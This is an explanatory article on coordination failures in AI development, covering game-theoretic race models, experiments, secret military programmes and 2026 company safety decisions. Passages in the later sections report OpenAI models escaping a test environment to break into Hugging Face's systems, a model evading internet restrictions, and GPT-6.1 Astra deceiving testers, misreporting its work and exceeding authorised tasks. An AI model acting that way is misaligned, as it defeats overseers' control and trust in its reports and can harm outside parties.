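# Coordination failures among AI researchers and secret military AI programmes

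## What a coordination failure is, and who develops AI

A coordination failure is an outcome that every party likes less than another they could have reached by acting together. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies described conditions that could lead to one. They wrote that each company and each country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, in a statement that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

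Many companies, state bodies and research groups build AI systems. No authority oversees all of them, and some of their work is secret. If being first brings a large enough advantage, each developer has reason to sacrifice safety for speed, which leads to a race. Military work makes coordination harder because a government that cannot see what its rival is building has to base its plans on guesses.

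Whether a result of competition counts as a failure depends on who the parties are. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of a price war. The firms would all earn more if they stopped undercutting one another, but their customers gain from the lower prices, and antitrust law exists partly to stop firms from cooperating in this way. By contrast, a race that lowers safety also hurts outsiders, because a dangerous system can harm people who never bought it.

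### Two games and their remedies

Suppose that two developers, A and B, each choose between holding back for the sake of safety and racing. In the tables below A's payoff comes first, and higher is better. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing pays whatever the other does:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and end with 1 each, when they could have had 10 each by holding back.

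Lower a single number, the payoff for racing alone, from 12 to 2, and the prisoner's dilemma turns into an assurance game:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each party would hold back if it were sure that the other would. But a race is also stable, because a party that expects the other to race prefers the 1 it gets by racing to the 0 it gets by holding back. The game's older name is the stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters keep their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing, so a hunter who doubts his companions goes after a rabbit himself. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applied the story to relations between states.

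Under Askell and colleagues' test, A should hold back if doing so has the higher expected payoff, given the probability *p* it assigns to B holding back. In the assurance game above, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should hold back if *p* exceeds one ninth, or about 11 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 12*p* + (1 − *p*), which is more than 10*p* at every value of *p*, so A should race even if it is certain that B will hold back.

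The remedies therefore differ. Solving a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs, through fines, liability for harm, or a regulator who removes the unsafe option. Trust and information can solve an assurance game, such as the stag hunt, for example through inspections that let each side see that the other is holding back. Askell and colleagues note that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but the reverse is true of only some changes. Someone unsure which game is being played would therefore do better to work on the payoffs. This is feasible between companies under one government, and Askell and colleagues use it to explain why drug makers, who also gain from speed, do not race each other to the bottom on safety. It is much harder between states. Katzke and Futerman (2024), whose paper *The Manhattan Trap* is the source of the payoffs in the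 second table, doubt that any realistic promise could outweigh a state's fear for its survival. They put their hopes in verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement.

The 11 per cent figure makes the prospects look better than they are, though, because it assumes that holding back alone is only slightly worse than a shared race (0 against 1). If that payoff were −80, as it might be for a state that expected to lose its independence, the trust that A needs would rise to 91 per cent. Jervis similarly argued that a hunter who will starve unless he eats today will chase the rabbit, however much he likes venison and trusts his friends.

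Repetition helps in both games because parties that meet repeatedly can reward restraint and punish its absence, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma comes to resemble a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues caution, in a point that has become more relevant since 2019, that if AI advances very fast, the contest looks more like a single round, with no later chance to retaliate.

### Which game describes AI

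Some races are not coordination failures. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe option earn 2 points each in a round, and two who both choose the safe one earn 1. Racing is then the better outcome for both, a structure that game theorists call Deadlock. Over the whole race, a pair that always plays safe can expect 59 points each, and a pair that always plays unsafe 68, before any allowance for disaster. Only the risk of disaster can make safety the better joint choice, and it does so once the risk that unsafe players build up passes about 13 per cent. Someone who thinks the dangers of AI are small can therefore see the companies' haste as healthy competition. Being first may also be less of an advantage than is commonly assumed. Askell and colleagues cite research on other industries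 in which late entrants often did better, because they could copy the leader's work and learn from its mistakes.

People who do take the danger seriously usually describe the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the July statement, saying that no lab "can afford" to slow down alone. The employees' own phrase, "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", is weaker and fits either game.

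Katzke and Futerman argue for the assurance game, at least between the United States and China and at least for superintelligence, a system that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They start from the premise, held by those who want to race, that the first state to own such a system would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a rival has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. They add that a system able to defeat every army would threaten its own builder's survival if it escaped control, and would give whoever ran it enormous power over their fellow citizens. Winning such a race is therefore worth less than shared restraint, which is why it has the low payoff of 2.

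The weak point is how sure a state has to be that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman themselves give the example of a United States that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it races. If inspection or some other measure brought the 20 per cent below 10, the same calculation would favour restraint.

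In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each either pause or race, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Which game the states are in, and so what they do, depends on four things: how bad they think the catastrophe would be, how much the winner gains, how uncertain it is that superintelligence can be built, and how far ahead the leader is (the capability gap). When the states are level and fear the catastrophe less than they fear losing, both race; this case includes the prisoner's dilemma. If they expect a worse catastrophe, they can be in an assurance game, and if they expect a bad enough one, each pauses whatever the other does. When the gap is wide, the leader may pause while the laggard takes the opportunity to race. A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains less, or when there is moderate doubt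 about whether superintelligence is possible.

The model is crude. It reduces the world to two states, and its 15 per cent figure is an interpretation of surveys in which experts disagree widely. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The authors concede that the room for a pause looks small at present. But the model does help explain why some people call the race a prisoner's dilemma and others call it an assurance game. They differ mainly over what winning alone would be worth, which depends on how likely the winner is to keep control of the AI it has built.

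### The security dilemma

States also face what Jervis describes as the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever the Admiralty intended. Jervis argued that the dilemma eases where defence is easier than attack, and where others can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. With AI, the two are hard to tell apart. In April 2026, Axios reports, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit flaws that had lain hidden in common software for nearly two decades. A government could use such a model to repair its own networks or to break into a rival's, and the rival cannot tell which just from knowing that the model exists. Jervis also quotes a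 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

### Who the developers are

As of late 2026, a few American companies build most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. A count of LinkedIn profiles from 28 July 2026, which thezvi quotes, gave 10,473 people at OpenAI, 10,219 at Google DeepMind and 5,567 at Anthropic, though far from all of them do research.

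Chinese companies are close behind. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a road map to superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. Many Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. Axios reports that these models are closing the gap with American ones and putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government. American developers disagree about what to do. When supporters of open-weight models published a joint letter in the summer of 2026, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by warning about authoritarian governments building stronger models than America's, and denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open weights.

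As far as the public record shows, governments mostly fund, regulate and buy frontier models, including for their armed forces. Recent US regulation has been heavy-handed. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another model. Universities and small groups still produce much of the published research, but few can afford the compute (chips and processing power) that a frontier model needs. They, like anyone else, can build on strong open-weight models.

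*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to list every project aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) updated the list and recounted the 2017 projects with better search methods.

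| | 2017, first count | 2017, recounted | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| Projects with known military ties | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The increase from 45 to 72 projects is therefore almost entirely due to a more thorough search. Most of the projects were small, and the top size class began at about 50 full-time staff. The United States led 32 of them and China led five. Americans took part in six of the nine projects with any Chinese involvement, which hardly suggests a race between the two countries.

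Fitzgerald and colleagues counted any military funding or collaboration as a tie. Most of the nine projects did basic research on grants from bodies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Two had more practical military links. Cyc had worked on terrorism analysis for US defence agencies, and a company attached to the Soar project advertised military applications. Nine is a minimum, because the evidence ruled out military ties for only two of the other projects and was inconclusive for the remaining 61.

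The method had larger blind spots. The researchers relied on open sources, mostly in English. They left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models, unless the project declared AGI as its goal. They also found six projects that had been active in 2017 without any public presence, and guessed that about as many were invisible in 2020. That guess is based on projects that later became public, so it does not cover those that never do. The researchers placed secret military programmes outside the survey's scope, but still took the absence of large government projects as a sign that no government was then pursuing AGI aggressively for strategic advantage. This inference is fair for openly declared projects, but they could not have learned anything about hidden ones from a survey of published material.

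### Kinds of secrecy

Ordinary corporate secrecy hides much of what outsiders cannot see. A company may keep a model to itself for commercial reasons, or because it thinks releasing it would be unsafe. The deployment lag is the time between a company reaching a capability and outsiders being able to see it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that one of them was what OpenAI called an "internal-only research prototype", which it had never meant to release. Without the break-in, the public might never have heard of it. But corporate secrets can still get out, because staff change employers and courts and regulators can demand documents.

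A classified programme is government work whose content is secret by law, though its existence may be public. A rival may know the name of the office, the contractor and perhaps the budget without knowing what the programme can do.

The United States also runs special access programmes, which restrict access more tightly than a security clearance alone. Some, popularly called "black projects", are unacknowledged, meaning the government does not publicly admit they exist. The US Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for years before acknowledging it in 1988. An unacknowledged programme can be lawful under US law, and a few members of Congress may know of it.

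A covert programme is one whose owners hide its existence from rivals, the public or treaty partners. An unacknowledged special access programme is covert even if it breaks no promise. Work that a state secretly continues after agreeing by treaty to stop is also covert, and the state has to deceive inspectors as well as the press. Inspectors can visit a declared laboratory and compare what they find with what its government has reported, but they have to find an undeclared laboratory before they can inspect it.

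## How a race lowers safety effort

A race can lower safety effort even when nobody hides anything. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how much effort a team can put into safety without losing the race when a rival is close behind. The paper was first a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in a journal in 2016. Most later models of AI races build on it.

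### A race between two teams

Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The outcome for everyone then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

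A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is the loss the team feels when a rival wins safely. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider values of *e* above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

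Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by a capability gap of Δ. The follower can overtake only by being less safe than the leader, by slightly more than Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can do one of two things:

- It can stay behind. The leader then succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.
- It can undercut the leader, by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, and can expect about *s* − Δ.

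Undercutting is worthwhile if *s* − Δ is more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it settles at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

Suppose the gap is 0.3, enmity is 0.6, and the leader tries a safety level of 0.7. The follower can expect 0.7 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.28 if it stays behind, but almost 0.4 if it wins by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.4, so it makes the cut. To stay ahead, the leader has to come down to 0.5, where the follower can expect 0.2 from either choice. The leader still wins, but with a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity is 1, the follower gets nothing by staying behind, so the leader has to come down to 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

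With enmity at 0.6, this is a coordination failure. If the follower could promise not to undercut, the leader would take full precautions, raising the leader's payoff from 0.5 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.4. With enmity at 1, the follower gets nothing either way, so it has no reason to make the promise.

Under the formula, the leader becomes safer if the gap widens or enmity falls. People who want one country or company to stay well ahead are in effect relying on a wider gap, while those who want joint projects and better relations are relying on lower enmity. These approaches can conflict. If a leader raises the gap from 0.3 to 0.4 by methods its rival resents, and this raises enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.44.

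### More teams, more enmity, more knowledge

To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. They then compare three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. With µ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

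| | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk of disaster never falls when enmity increases or µ decreases. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams reduce their safety effort, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many competitors. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

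Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about where they stand, because each then gains little by cutting its precautions. With two teams, full enmity and µ at 2, cutting safety by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by only 0.005. It also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005 that cancels the gain. A team that can see a rival just behind it has more reason to cut safety, because it knows it will lose otherwise.

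However, full knowledge can be much safer than partial knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. With two teams, enmity at 0.2 and µ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 72 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 35 per cent if each also knows the other's. With full knowledge, a leading team can see when it is comfortably ahead and has less need to skimp on safety. If it knows only that its own capability is modest, it has to fear that a rival is close.

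In the model, the harm comes from knowledge of capability, so the result is not a general argument against openness. The inspections that Katzke and Futerman hope for would instead give each side knowledge of the other's restraint. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need. In 2013 they also thought that total ignorance was close to the real situation, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is less true now that companies test each new model against their rivals' models.

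The model leaves out a great deal. Teams cannot invest to raise their capability, share safety work, stop racing, or sign an agreement. The race has one finish line, and teams earn nothing before it. Precautions always slow a team down, though in practice some of the same work also makes a product better. No customer, court or regulator punishes a careless team, and the people a disaster would harm have no say. Armstrong and colleagues mention other simplifications, including that all teams feel the same enmity and that any information they have is exact.

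### When regulation helps and when it harms

In that model the group never gains from haste, but it sometimes does in the one Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built in *To regulate or not*. Developers in a population meet in pairs to race. A safe developer spends resources on precautions and moves at normal speed. An unsafe one spends none and moves faster, say one and a half times as fast, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. Some developers start out safe and then copy whatever their rival did last. Over time, developers imitate the strategies that have brought the largest gains.

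In a short race, the final prize is much larger than any income along the way. Two unsafe developers reach it sooner, so before allowing for setbacks they earn 1.5 times as much per unit of time as two safe ones. If the risk of a setback is *p*, this ratio becomes 1.5(1 − *p*), which falls below 1 once *p* passes one third. Above that point, both would do better by being safe. But an unsafe developer who competes with a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour keeps spreading until *p* reaches about 78 per cent.

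Regulation therefore helps when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent, where all developers would gain from safety but will not choose it. Above 78 per cent, they choose it anyway. Below 33 per cent, enforcing safety would leave them worse off than letting them rush. With more than two developers, the range in which regulation helps extends upwards, and developers no longer choose safety voluntarily at any level of risk, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the others.

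In a long race, by contrast, income along the way matters more than the prize, and a developer caught behaving unsafely loses that income. Safe behaviour then spreads by itself, sometimes even where the risk is so low that moving faster would be more beneficial. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in those cases.

All these thresholds depend on whose losses count. Han and colleagues measure welfare as the average payoff of the developers, and when they let a setback spread, it reaches only other participants in the race. If an accident would also hurt people outside the race, safety becomes the better choice for society at a risk below 33 per cent, and perhaps far below. The case against regulation is good for risks that developers bear themselves, such as a failed product, but much weaker for the disasters that Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

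### A race between paid volunteers

Han later helped test a similar game with real people. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, he and Elias Fernández Domingos recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and analysed the choices of 338. Players were paired, and each played a company. In every round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

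Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. This risk rose with how often the winner had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The loser ran no such risk and kept the small sums earned in each round.

The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance, and the predictions failed. They expected players to choose the unsafe option less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but players chose it 56.4 per cent of the time at the higher maximum and 55.8 per cent at the lower. The researchers also measured players' appetite for risk by offering a choice of six gambles, but this did not predict how they raced.

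The unsafe share was higher in the 10 per cent group, at 64.0 per cent. The difference from the other two groups was fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing the early results, and its members played months later. About 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

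The findings that gave the paper its title came from exploring the data afterwards. The clearest is that players copied each other. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After rounds in which both players had been safe, players who were behind were more likely to turn unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After rounds in which both had been unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that leaders were slightly more likely to stay unsafe. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the effects of the rival's last move and of race position both narrowly miss significance.

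The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it does not show whether competition made people play less safely than they would have alone. The stakes were a couple of pounds, and only the player who took the risk could suffer from it. When the maximum risk was 90 per cent, the best of the simple strategies that the researchers compared was to start safe and then copy the rival. Yet players chose the unsafe option more than half the time, which is hard to explain by calculation.

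### Role-playing the race

The players in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) were better informed. The paper reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that three of the paper's four authors ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. Teams decide what research to fund and what policies to pursue, openly or in secret, and a facilitator decides the results with the help of dice. The game usually ends when somebody builds "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

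Some outcomes recurred across the games. Companies told governments how much safety mattered but gave it low priority themselves, often leaving it until the very end. Companies usually sided with their own governments, and spying and hacking were widespread. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In the few games where the sides agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, somebody usually cheated. The best endings came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years and agreed on ways to check one another.

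In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay deployment because of safety concerns, but no team took it. Many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to, so ignorance of the danger is not a good explanation.

The game itself may be a better explanation. Its designers gave the teams victory conditions and a limited number of turns, so a player who delays on the last turn does not finish. Players also don't lose a real company or their lives if the dice go badly. The facilitators helped to design the game, judged the players' moves and then wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that they may have steered the story. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory for much of the rest. Players came largely from circles that already worried about AI races and may have acted out what they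 expected to happen. Role-play can reveal moves that an equation leaves out, such as the loser's attack, but it is poor evidence of how often real companies or governments would make them.

### Anthropic drops a promise

Real companies have more at stake than volunteers or players. From September 2023, Anthropic had a public policy of not training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. On 24 February 2026 it dropped that commitment. In the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company attributed the change to a "collective action problem". The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive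 told TIME, in an interview quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

An appendix to the policy comes close to the formula Δ/*e*. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could do the work of large teams of top researchers, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic's second promise fits the assurance game, in which each side holds back if it is sure the other will. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will delay until it can match them.

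The decision is weaker evidence than it first seems, because the old promise was never absolute. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. They had already thought the company was unlikely to pause. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and it conceded that the situation it feared, of pausing while others raced on, "has not yet arisen". In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

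In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons besides its rivals. It wrote that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also complained of an anti-regulatory political climate and noted that no company could currently meet the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft. A company that finds its promises too burdensome also has an obvious motive to blame its competitors.

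Anthropic, then, gave up a promise about future safety effort because of a race it expected to face. This is still the mechanism Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which each team lowers its safety a little in response to the others. Williams and Freund worry that the many companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's may treat the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. On balance, though, Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger costly safeguards or even a pause.

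### OpenAI shelves a model

Seven months later, on 28 September 2026, a close competitor, OpenAI, said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The simple model does not predict this decision. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised, without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

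Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at complex tasks and less likely to abandon them early. The same persistence could lead it to continue without permission. OpenAI chose not to release the model, giving up the chance to ship a more capable product ahead of its rivals.

But OpenAI lost only some revenue by cancelling the model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two further models, Sol and Luna, the week before, so it still had plenty to sell. It also kept refining the underlying model, so it did not lose its place in the race. Customers would also have noticed the faults, and a business has little use for an agent that misreports its own work, however fast it is.

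OpenAI's other decisions in 2026 are better evidence because they slowed development itself. After two of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused new training for two weeks and improved its monitoring, as Fortune (2026) reported. The company had taken a week to learn of the break-in. On 20 September, a model in training got around restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and some other uses of its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

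Both halts came after something had gone wrong, but in August OpenAI acted on its own test results. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that the first GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, so it expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI still released the model within about a month.

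Companies under heavy competitive pressure can thus accept delays of weeks. None of these cases shows whether a company would stop for a year while a rival caught up, if safety required it. Anthropic said it could no longer make promises about that situation.

### Does safety pay?

Critics of the racing argument say that it ignores the commercial penalties for carelessness. A company with a reputation for dangerous products loses customers and staff, an accident can bring lawsuits and new regulation, and business clients want reliable systems. If they are right, competition should push companies towards safety, as it has in other industries with strict liability and demanding buyers.

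The two-team race can easily include penalties like these. If a follower that overtakes by cutting safety loses a further 0.2 in fines, lost sales or damage to its reputation, undercutting is worthwhile only when *s* is above (Δ + 0.2)/*e*. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity at 1, the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and with a penalty of 0.7 the leader could be completely safe. The critics are therefore disputing how strong the pressure is, and they could be right even if there is a race.

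Some evidence supports them. Anthropic hoped its first safety policy would set off a "race to the top", and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have now done so, and note that such policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic also found that it could implement its stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse alone, at reasonable cost. Its new policy commits it to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that costs no more, but not to delay a model to do so.

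However, these rewards are smaller for preventing more serious harms. Customers punish faults that they can see and that affect them, such as an agent that lies about its work. They have much less reason to pay for precautions against a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people. Liability covers more of that harm, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, so damages far beyond its assets deter it no more than damages that would just bankrupt it. Companies also give up much less by writing a safety policy than by accepting a long delay, so the spread of such policies through the industry is weak evidence of which companies would accept the delay.

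The length of the race also matters. In the model by Han and colleagues, the chance of being caught represents this kind of punishment, since nobody uses the products of a developer known to be unsafe. It does a lot to keep developers safe in a long race, where they depend on sales, but very little in a short one, where a single prize at the end outweighs any lost sales. A company has good reason to protect its reputation if it expects decades of ordinary competition, but much less if it believes the first superintelligence is a year or two away and will decide everything.

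Reputation and liability deter safety shortcuts only if outsiders can find out what a developer has done. Buyers and courts can judge a product on sale, but they cannot punish shortcuts in a model that a company uses only internally or in a classified programme with no customers.

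## How one project acting alone can put everyone at risk

A developer with no rival to beat can still endanger everyone else by misjudging a risk. The more developers can take a dangerous step without anyone's consent, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge the risk and go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

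### One mistake is enough

Suppose *N* parties can each take some action, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. They all want what is best for everyone, but the action would do more harm than good. Each party estimates the action's value with some random error, and acts if its estimate is above zero. If the errors are independent and each party has probability *p* of wrongly deciding to act, all the parties hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

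With *p* at 0.05, that chance is 23 per cent for 5 parties and 64 per cent for 20, although each party is right 95 per cent of the time. The party with the most favourable estimate decides the outcome, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high, even though nobody in the model is selfish or systematically optimistic. Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, because whoever most overrates an item tends to win it and pay too much.

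A good action is blocked only if every party wrongly rejects it. If five parties each independently have a 5 per cent chance of doing so, all five will reject it only about once in three million cases.

In practice, AI developers' errors are not independent, because developers read the same research, run similar tests and hire one another's staff. The next table gives the chance that somebody acts when *p* is 0.05 and errors follow a bell curve. In the middle column, half the variation in the errors comes from a source all parties share.

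| | Independent errors | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 parties | 23% | 17% | 5% |
| 20 parties | 64% | 34% | 5% |

Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make second opinions less useful. A majority of five parties would approve the harmful action only about once in 860 times if their errors were independent, but as often as any single party would if their errors were fully shared.

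The curse can affect developers who are not rivals, as long as they decide independently. In the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled, teams that do not mind who wins take full precautions, but the curse would still affect them because they could disagree about what was safe. Better relations between developers would not remove it unless they also compared their judgements or agreed on who decides. Racing can also make the curse worse, because a company in a hurry has a motive to believe that its model is safe, which raises *p*.

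### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias towards action.

The most obvious way to reduce this risk is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. But the parties may not know about one another, the evidence itself may be dangerous, and people often still disagree after hearing all the arguments.

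A party that cannot consult the others can correct its own estimate by asking what the action is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful, because its own decision matters only in that case. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the action's true value and the errors in estimating it both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone party should act on any estimate above 0, but each of two parties should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that parties who allow for the unilateralist's curse largely escape it. But they need a rough idea of how many others could act, which is hard to get if some work in secret.

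Parties can also keep their own opinion but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". They might follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following year could agree on safety guidelines.

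If only those able to act can vote, the millions of people whom the action would affect have no say, and neither does anyone who could have developed the technology but thought it too dangerous. This is a serious problem for AI, because a vote among the developers of frontier models would leave out everyone who declined to build one. National laws have a similar weakness, because the country with the most favourable view of the action is the most likely to allow it.

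Requiring everyone's consent would create the opposite problem. If any one of 20 parties can block a good action, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, somebody will block it 64 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give as examples vetoes in the United Nations Security Council and treaties that take effect only when every signatory has ratified them. An agreement to slow down AI could fail for the same reason if it needed every developer's signature.

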